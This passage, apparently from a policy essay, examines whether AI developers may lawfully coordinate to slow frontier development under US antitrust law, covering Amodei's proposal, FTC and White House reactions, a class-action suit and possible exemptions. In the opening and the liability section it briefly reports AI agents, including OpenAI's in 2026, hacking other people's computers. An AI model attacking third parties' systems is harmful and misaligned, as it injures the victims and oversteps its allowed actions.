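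A record like that would make an unfairness case much easier than it would have been in 2023. An enforcer would no longer have to predict that agents might attack someone's computers, because agents had already done so more than once. The record would help less in a case about extinction, because several hacks are good evidence that more hacks are likely, but not that everyone's death is likely in the sense the statute requires.

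### The Trump administration's reply

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied to Amodei on the same day Khan did. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability should discipline AI companies and opposed government approval of models. In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers and are known for long lines. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

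Sacks was right that each company could lawfully slow down alone. But that does not help with the problem Amodei described, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to one that doesn't.

Two days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in a speech at Georgetown University that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask the government for many new rules and for relief from antitrust law at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when they also asked for an antitrust exemption. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) called the speech the first public sign of how the administration saw the request. Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's policy on AI.

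By October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", Law360 reported. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors.

| Person | On an antitrust exemption | On new AI regulation | Restraint they emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wanted a narrow one for safety talks | In favor | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace |
| Khan | Said existing law has no AI exemption | In favor | Enforcement of existing law, then a new statute |
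| Ferguson | "Deeply suspicious" | Suspicious when incumbents ask for it | Left AI policy to Trump |
| Sacks | Told companies to ask for nothing | Against government approval of models | Product liability |

Khan and Ferguson were both suspicious of powerful companies that ask for special treatment. Ferguson's remark about barriers to entry raised almost the same worry about capture that Khan had described to Krugman in July.

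Ferguson's and Khan's reasons differ most over regulation. Ferguson was suspicious of the exemption partly because the companies also supported new rules. Khan worried that companies would shape the rules or escape them, but she still wanted Congress to act. If the developers had asked for an exemption but not for regulation, Ferguson's stated objection would have been much weaker. Khan's would have been stronger, because the companies would have been asking to police themselves without any law to back it up.

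Sacks and Khan also both said that companies are responsible for dangerous products. But Sacks offered liability in place of government approval, while Khan treated existing law as the minimum companies should expect.

Ferguson's argument rests on sound economics. If four developers agree to release a new model every nine months instead of every six, a fifth that keeps to six will take their customers, and their agreement will probably collapse. But if the government also requires $200 million of testing before each release, the fifth company may never get started, and the other four can keep to their slower schedule. A cartel would therefore want both the exemption and the regulation.

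But so would developers who sincerely feared a catastrophe. They would see a fifth company that ignored the pact as a danger as well as a competitor, and would expect a voluntary slowdown to achieve little if that company could race ahead. Since honest and dishonest developers would ask for the same two things, asking for both is weak evidence that the companies are lying. It is still a good reason to look closely at the details, including how long the exemption lasts, who supervises it, and whether a small company can afford the tests.

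Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* described Ferguson as questioning the companies' sincerity. A lawsuit filed three days after his speech showed that a court would not need to decide whether they were sincere.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18 four consumers filed a class action in federal court in the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want a jury trial, an injunction and three times their damages. They allege harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

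The plaintiffs relied on press reports and executives' public statements, and had no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and the response to it was an acceptance, so the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reported that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake.

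The plaintiffs don't have to dispute the companies' sincerity, because after the engineers' decision it makes little difference to whether a restraint is legal. They can accept everything Amodei wrote about the risk and still argue that he proposed an illegal agreement.

The plaintiffs have more trouble proving that an agreement existed. Altman's statement that he agreed with Amodei is a shared opinion, and his promise to match Anthropic on evaluators limits nobody's output. Each company could say that it had decided its own pace. Lehane's statement is more damaging, because it suggests that three of the companies had been working together for weeks before anyone sued. That work was probably lawful if they were comparing attacks by rogue agents, but it may not have been if they were discussing release dates. The plaintiffs would need internal documents to find out, and they would get those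 only if the judge let the case go forward.

They would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed customers. Without it, a subscriber paying $20 a month for a chatbot might have a better one by now, but nobody can observe the model a company would otherwise have released. The market did not obviously slow down, either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google was continuing to accelerate its releases.

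For companies that want to obey the law, the most worrying part of the suit is that the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence against the companies. In response to Amodei's essay, they point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They then cite his request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Companies may lawfully ask Congress for an exemption, even together, so the request itself cannot be the violation. But if a court accepts it as evidence of guilt, other companies will learn not to ask whether their plans are legal.

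The FTC could not have protected the companies from this suit even under a friendlier chair, because its advice does not bind private plaintiffs.

It is unclear how far the case has progressed since September.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

In February 2026, months before Amodei's essay, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into whether they should issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could fill the gap that Khan's Commission left when it withdrew the old guidelines. It is unclear whether the inquiry has produced anything. Experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November, which suggests that none had appeared by then.

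The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, regularly consults a panel of antitrust specialists with differing politics. It asked them whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most panelists opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

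One panelist opposed an exemption, writing that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought Congress was unlikely to write a coherent exemption and added, "But please, no exemption." A third preferred guidance because the agencies could amend or withdraw it when the technology changed. At least one panelist was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without one.

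The panel disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Some panelists thought the rule of reason already allows legitimate safety work. One objected that this approach would encourage enforcers to weigh competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and the agencies are not qualified to do. That objection was right about the hardest case, an agreement on pace, because the rule of reason does not count such an agreement's most important benefit. The other panelists were right that the rule allows shared tests and warnings.

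The Chamber did not name the panelists in its summary or say how many held each view, so this is a collection of informed opinions rather than a poll. Still, it is striking that so few experts assembled by a business group wanted Congress to exempt some of the country's most valuable companies. The panelists sided with Khan on the exemption, but their wish for guidance counts against her Commission's decision to withdraw the old guidelines without replacing them.

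Several panelists suggested business review letters from the Justice Department or advisory opinions from the FTC. One wanted "prompt (!)" answers, and the urgency was reasonable given how fast the companies said AI was advancing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, described several existing routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. He thought these gave companies more room to work together than the argument over a waiver implied. Even Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, proposed a way to structure safety talks.

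People who disagreed about the companies' motives could therefore agree that the companies should be able to talk about safety. An agreement on pace had far less support, and agency guidance could not have made one legal if it was otherwise illegal.

### From a waiver to a statute

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September he had described the second step of his plan as coordination among companies, but now he described it as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI", and he outlined legislation to do it. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators inside their offices. It would also set speed limits, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still thought stopping AI development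 altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their competitors. The wait would also apply to companies that had never wanted to slow down. Amodei was now taking his argument to Congress, as Justice Stevens had advised in the engineers' case.

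He had also moved closer to Khan's position. He warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Khan had said much the same on television eight weeks earlier. But the essay did not answer Ferguson's objection, because a large developer was still asking for rules that its smaller competitors would have to follow.

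Democrats, who had joined the calls for a bill, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton expected that they could pass one but that the White House might not welcome it, since Trump had dismissed calls for regulation.

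## Can an enforcer take catastrophic risk seriously and still distrust industry coordination?

Even if the new Congress takes up Amodei's plan in January 2027, a statute could be a long way off. Until one passes, antitrust enforcers have to decide how to treat developers who want to slow down together. Someone who feared a disaster could accuse Khan, or any enforcer with her views, of contradicting herself:

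1. There is a substantial chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. (Khan once said 15%.)
2. Racing between developers makes a catastrophe more likely.
3. Developers can slow down only by agreeing with one another.
4. An enforcer who distrusts such agreements deters developers from making them.

If all four are true, a distrustful enforcer seems to make a catastrophe more likely. But the argument also assumes that the agreements she deters would have made AI safer, and that the law lets her act on that belief.

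People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Bedoya doubts that the danger is so great. Khan's claim that companies without rivals grow careless gives some reason to doubt the second premise. Those who would rely on public rules or on liability deny that developers need an agreement in order to slow down. Those who suspect a pretext doubt that the agreements would make AI safer. Someone who stresses the limits of an enforcer's job can accept all four premises and still think the enforcer should apply the law as it stands.

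### The case for letting rivals cooperate

Scholars were making the case for cooperation between AI companies before ChatGPT was released. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) describes a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took more care, but each expects to gain by taking less. The paper suggests that existing incentives to develop AI responsibly might be too weak, and that competition could weaken them further.

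Askell and her colleagues listed five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to do the same, gains a lot when everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by cheating, and would suffer if everyone cheated. A pact mainly helps with trust. A government could work on the other conditions, for example by fining careless developers so that they gain less by cheating. The argument therefore supports cooperation without showing that it has to come from a private agreement, and Askell and her colleagues left open what part governments and legal institutions should play.

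*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that, despite the engineers' case, joint work between AI labs can benefit consumers and build trust within the industry if the right antitrust procedures are in place. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield later asked whether agreements between AI companies could be legal, and how to structure them to hold up in court.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes the fullest argument that antitrust law deters useful safety work. Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit, and that agencies don't open costly investigations just because competitors are talking. But a cautious company also considers that if its lawyers are wrong, it could face years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general whom a friendly federal agency cannot restrain. It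 might decide against telling its rivals about near misses, sharing computing power for safety tests, or letting a competitor examine an unreleased model.

There is some evidence for the fourth premise, though not much. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance, and when it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. But members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share information in March 2025, and in 2026 three of the largest developers worked together for weeks without a waiver. Enforcers were paying attention to such collaboration. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said his team wanted American AI to dominate but also wanted companies to stay within the law when they shared information and collaborated. They discussed this "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust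 chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The premise is plausible for careful companies, but nobody has measured how much cooperation the law prevents.

The argument matters most for a joint pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. Felstead explains that none of them could be confident the others would follow. Any company could have lawfully stopped by itself, so antitrust law was not the only obstacle. But to be confident that the others would stop too, developers would need commitments, a way to check on one another, and consequences for cheating. All of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, so a more effective pact would also be easier to challenge in court.

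Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a coordination scheme that shows how much antitrust risk depends on design. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had understood the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

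If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. If the developers sign a contract with each other to pause, a court might condemn it outright. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests the models and tells everyone when to pause. That is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Only a pause required by law binds every developer without putting any of them at legal risk.

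### Public rules instead of private pacts

An enforcer can agree that developers should slow down and think the government should make them do it. This was Khan's position by October 2026, when she called on Congress to legislate. It contradicts the third premise, because a developer that is legally required to slow down does not need promises from its rivals.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, support this view with an argument about market structure. They find that the AI industry is concentrated at several levels, from its inputs upward, and expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They also argue that important parts of the industry are stable enough to regulate even while the technology changes. Their subject is broader than catastrophe and includes the economic, political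 and national security effects of an unregulated oligopoly. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce panelist applied similar reasoning to safety, writing that the best policy was to regulate major developers in advance because they had "already proven" that they lacked the right incentives.

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that state bills usually define a catastrophe by its size, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. This is sensible because a regulator can ask about a disaster on that scale without taking a view on human extinction. But disclosure doesn't remove the pressure to race, and a developer can publish its safety framework, report every incident and still release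 its next model as early as possible.

Public rules may also arrive too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law can adapt. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, if AI could handle a one-hour task when a senator introduced a bill, it could handle a 64-hour task two years later. In June 2026, Felstead considered a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon.

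### If Congress does not act

An enforcer who says that Congress should solve the problem needs a plan in case Congress does nothing. States are one possibility. In late September 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government could let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. An article featured on ProMarket's *Big Tech* page similarly argues that states can facilitate a slowdown without the federal government.

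This kind of immunity dates from 1943, when the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop a state from replacing competition with regulation. The state must clearly adopt that policy and actively supervise the companies. The FTC has insisted on real supervision. In 1992 it persuaded the Court that title insurers had no immunity where state officials could veto their joint rates but did little to check them. In 2015 it won a case against a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practicing dentists, that had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening services out of the market. A state that only told AI companies to coordinate among themselves would therefore give them very little protection.

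Hospital mergers with a "certificate of public advantage" rely on the same immunity, so Khan's doubts about those certificates apply here too. AI companies could have as much influence as a large hospital system in a state that depended on them for jobs and taxes. A state law also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, and it might provoke a fight with the White House. But states have been willing to risk that fight. Six months after Trump warned them not to regulate AI, a growing number were doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

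The President could also use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead suggests further research on this option. It would require a president who wanted the companies to slow down and would supervise them properly, but Trump's administration was hostile to their request.

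Hanley and Rao, on the antimonopoly side, give a more modest answer. They see their structured safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Going by ordinary antitrust practice, a careful structure might include an independent chair, a written agenda, a lawyer in the room, published minutes, a ban on discussing prices or release dates, and places for smaller developers. Such talks could spread warnings about dangerous models, but the ban on discussing release dates would rule out a joint slowdown.

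If Congress, the states and the President all fail to act, and an agreement among companies to slow down would prevent a disaster, an enforcer who blocks the agreement accepts a higher risk of catastrophe. Her preference for public rules doesn't lower that risk when no such rules exist, so she would need another reason to block the agreement.

### When safety is a cover story

An enforcer who takes catastrophic risk seriously might still distrust a safety pact if she thought it was a sham. Felstead gives two examples of how easily a safety agreement could turn into an ordinary cartel. Two developers might agree never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they could afford to keep testing them. Or one might take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. The companies could defend either deal as responsible, but customers would pay more or have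 less choice.

The enforcer can't easily tell which deals are really about safety. The companies know much more than she does about their models, and judging whether a capability is too dangerous to release takes expertise that an antitrust agency doesn't have. An executive may also sincerely fear a disaster and be pleased that the precaution against it hurts a competitor.

But an enforcer may do better to judge a pact by its terms than by its members' sincerity. The enforcer can ask what the pact obliges members to do, whether an outsider can verify that they do it, and when it ends. If every member has to stop training large models for six months and an auditor can inspect their data centers, the pause will slow them down whatever their motives. Those terms wouldn't make the agreement legal, but they would address the complaint that nobody can check a safety claim, so an enforcer who still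 rejected the pact would need a different argument.

The two possible mistakes are also unequal. An enforcer who allows a sham agreement can sue later, break it up and make the companies pay, but nobody can correct the error if she blocks a sincere pact and the disaster happens. Antitrust lawyers often worry about condemning useful conduct by mistake, but the harm they usually have in mind is a product reaching the market late, which is far less serious than the end of civilization.

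Her best reply is that a sham might also do permanent damage, because companies could cite it as proof that they were already dealing with the problem, and Congress might drop a law that would have worked.

### Making each developer pay for its own risks

Khan and Sacks both favored some form of developer liability for harm, which could slow developers down without an agreement among them. In the terms Askell and her colleagues use, liability makes cheating less profitable, and each company knows that its rivals face the same rule.

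Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as the standard of care. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that skipped a test could not escape a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors had skipped it too.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion releases a model with a 0.1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $500 million, or 1% of the harm. A $1 billion test that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company twice its expected loss.

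Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring insurance, or by fining companies for running the risk even when nothing goes wrong. But no insurer could cover $50 trillion, and fines for dangerous conduct would again depend on public rules. Liability works much better against hacks like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in 2026, because the victims can sue, the company can pay for the damage, and other developers can learn from the verdict.

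### What an enforcer is allowed to believe

Finally, an official's estimate of the danger does not change her legal powers. Khan made this point when she told the hosts of *Hard Fork* that thinking about catastrophe was not her job. An antitrust enforcer who fears extinction may not give AI companies an exemption that only Congress can grant, just as a tax inspector who regards climate change as an emergency may not excuse a solar company from its taxes.

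This argument is better than it may first appear, because the alternative would give enforcers a great deal of power. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panelists warned that if agencies accepted one benefit unrelated to competition, they could end up considering "myriad other such factors" drawn from the social and economic goals of the day. If the FTC could excuse a cartel for making AI safer, it could also excuse one for serving the president's trade policy. That is a realistic worry now that the president can fire commissioners at will.

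But enforcers have discretion over which cases to bring, what guidance to publish, how quickly to answer a company's questions and what to recommend to Congress. It would have been well within Khan's role to tell developers which kinds of safety work the FTC did not want to challenge. Instead, her Commission voted in December 2024 to withdraw the guidelines on collaboration without replacing them.

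The limits of an enforcer's job therefore justify refusing to approve an illegal agreement, but not leaving companies to guess which agreements are legal. An enforcer who thought there was a 15% chance of extinction had more reason than most to explain clearly what the law allowed.

### What follows from a 15% risk

An illustrative calculation can show how much the conflict depends on the risk itself and how much on trust. Every number in it is an assumption except Khan's 15%, for which she gave no reasons.

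Suppose a sincere pact would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, from 15% to 13.5%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 120 million lives on average. Suppose a sham pact would do nothing for safety and would cost customers $100 billion. If society values a life at $10 million, that cost is equivalent to 10,000 lives. The enforcer should then allow the pact if the chance that it is sincere is more than about one in 12,000.

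On these assumptions, she would have to approve almost any cartel whose members cited extinction risk. If she takes the 15% literally, higher prices alone can't justify her distrust. Either she should refuse to let such rough probabilities decide legal questions, or she needs to believe that a sham safety agreement would itself make a catastrophe more likely.

That belief is reasonable. As well as discouraging legislation, a sham could commit every developer to a weak safety standard. Suppose it would raise the risk by one percentage point, from 15% to 16%, and ignore the cost to customers, which is now too small to matter. If *s* is the chance that the pact is sincere, allowing it breaks even when:

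*s* × 1.5 = (1 − *s*) × 1

An enforcer should allow the pact if the companies are more than 40% likely to be sincere. Two enforcers who both believe in the 15% risk of catastrophe can therefore reach opposite decisions, if one thinks the chance of sincerity is 60% and the other thinks it is 20%.

The size of the risk may not affect the answer. In this example, a sincere pact cuts the danger by a tenth and a sham raises it by a fifteenth. If those proportions stay the same, the pact breaks even at a 40% chance of being sincere, whether the original risk is 5%, 15% or 50%. A greater danger then makes the decision more important but doesn't change which choice is better. This is the best reason to think that fear of catastrophe and distrust of the industry are compatible.

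How much a sincere pact would achieve matters more. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. If half of the risk came from developers outside the pact, a sincere pact would cut the total by only 0.75 points, and the break-even point would rise to 57%. If the outsiders were also more careless and used the pause to take the lead, even a sincere pact might do more harm than good.

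Government supervision can help a lot or make things worse. Suppose a competent agency stops three-quarters of sham pacts before they do any harm, but the delay from its procedures reduces a sincere pact's benefit by a tenth. Now suppose the companies have captured the agency. The delay is the same, but the agency stops only a fifth of shams, and each one it misses adds two points to the risk instead of one because the agency's approval reassures Congress.

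| Supervision | Benefit of a sincere pact | Average harm of a sham | Break-even chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | 1 point | 40% |
| Competent agency | 1.35 points | 0.25 points | 16% |
| Captured agency | 1.35 points | 1.6 points | 54% |

The enforcer can allow a pact under a competent supervisor even if she thinks the companies are probably lying. If the supervisor is captured, the enforcer should be more suspicious than if there were no supervisor. Khan's findings about hospitals are a reason to take the last row seriously. The most useful question about an exemption may therefore be who would supervise it.

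### Four legal routes compared

Several options lie between leaving the law alone and giving the industry a general exemption. They differ in what they permit and who checks the companies' work.

| Route | What it could allow | Who checks | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC advisory opinion | A specific plan, such as a shared test | FTC, before the work starts | None |
| Justice Department review letter | A specific plan, such as a system for sharing warnings | Justice Department, before the work starts | None |
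| Narrow supervised exemption | Whatever Congress lists, possibly including a short pause | An agency, for as long as the exemption lasts | Yes, within its terms |
| Binding public rule | A slowdown that every covered developer must observe | A regulator and the courts | Strong, since companies are obeying the law |

Advisory opinions and review letters suit work that is probably legal already. They need no new statute, and an official sees the plan before it begins. But neither agency has to keep monitoring the work afterward, and neither can make an illegal pause legal. When a company asks for a review letter, the Justice Department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Felstead thinks the possibility of a refusal may be one reason AI companies have not asked, since they would have described their plans to a prosecutor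 and ended up more uncertain than before. Felstead suggests that the department could encourage requests, which would take almost no resources.

General guidance would reach more companies than letters, but the agencies would have to overcome their past objections to safe harbors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies also complained in 2024 about analytical methods that ignored advances in computer science and economics. Simply reissuing the old guidelines might not help the largest developers either, since Felstead doubts they could use the safety zones.

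A narrow exemption could go further. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a "Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act", which would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. This is a clever compromise, because companies would not have to fear triple damages for an honest mistake, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, including sham collaborations. The draft is mainly about sharing information, though, and "assistance" is a vague basis for a joint pause. Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026).

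Felstead would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover a pause, letting competitors limit output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. These conditions would remove much of the opportunity for a sham pause. They would also rule out the general slowdown that Amodei had in mind in September 2026, because it was a response to the speed of the whole industry rather than to a defect in one model.

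A slowdown like that would need a binding rule. It would avoid the problem in the engineers' case, but it could still create the barriers to entry that worried Ferguson. It would also apply to foreign companies only where American law could reach them.

An enforcer who shared both of Khan's attitudes could act without waiting for that rule. She could invite requests for letters about warnings and shared tests and answer them within weeks. She could ask Congress for an exemption like the Law Reform Institute's, with an expiration date and a supervisor that the industry did not choose. She could also keep treating a private agreement about release dates as a possible violation, while telling Congress plainly what she feared might happen if nobody had the power to order a delay.
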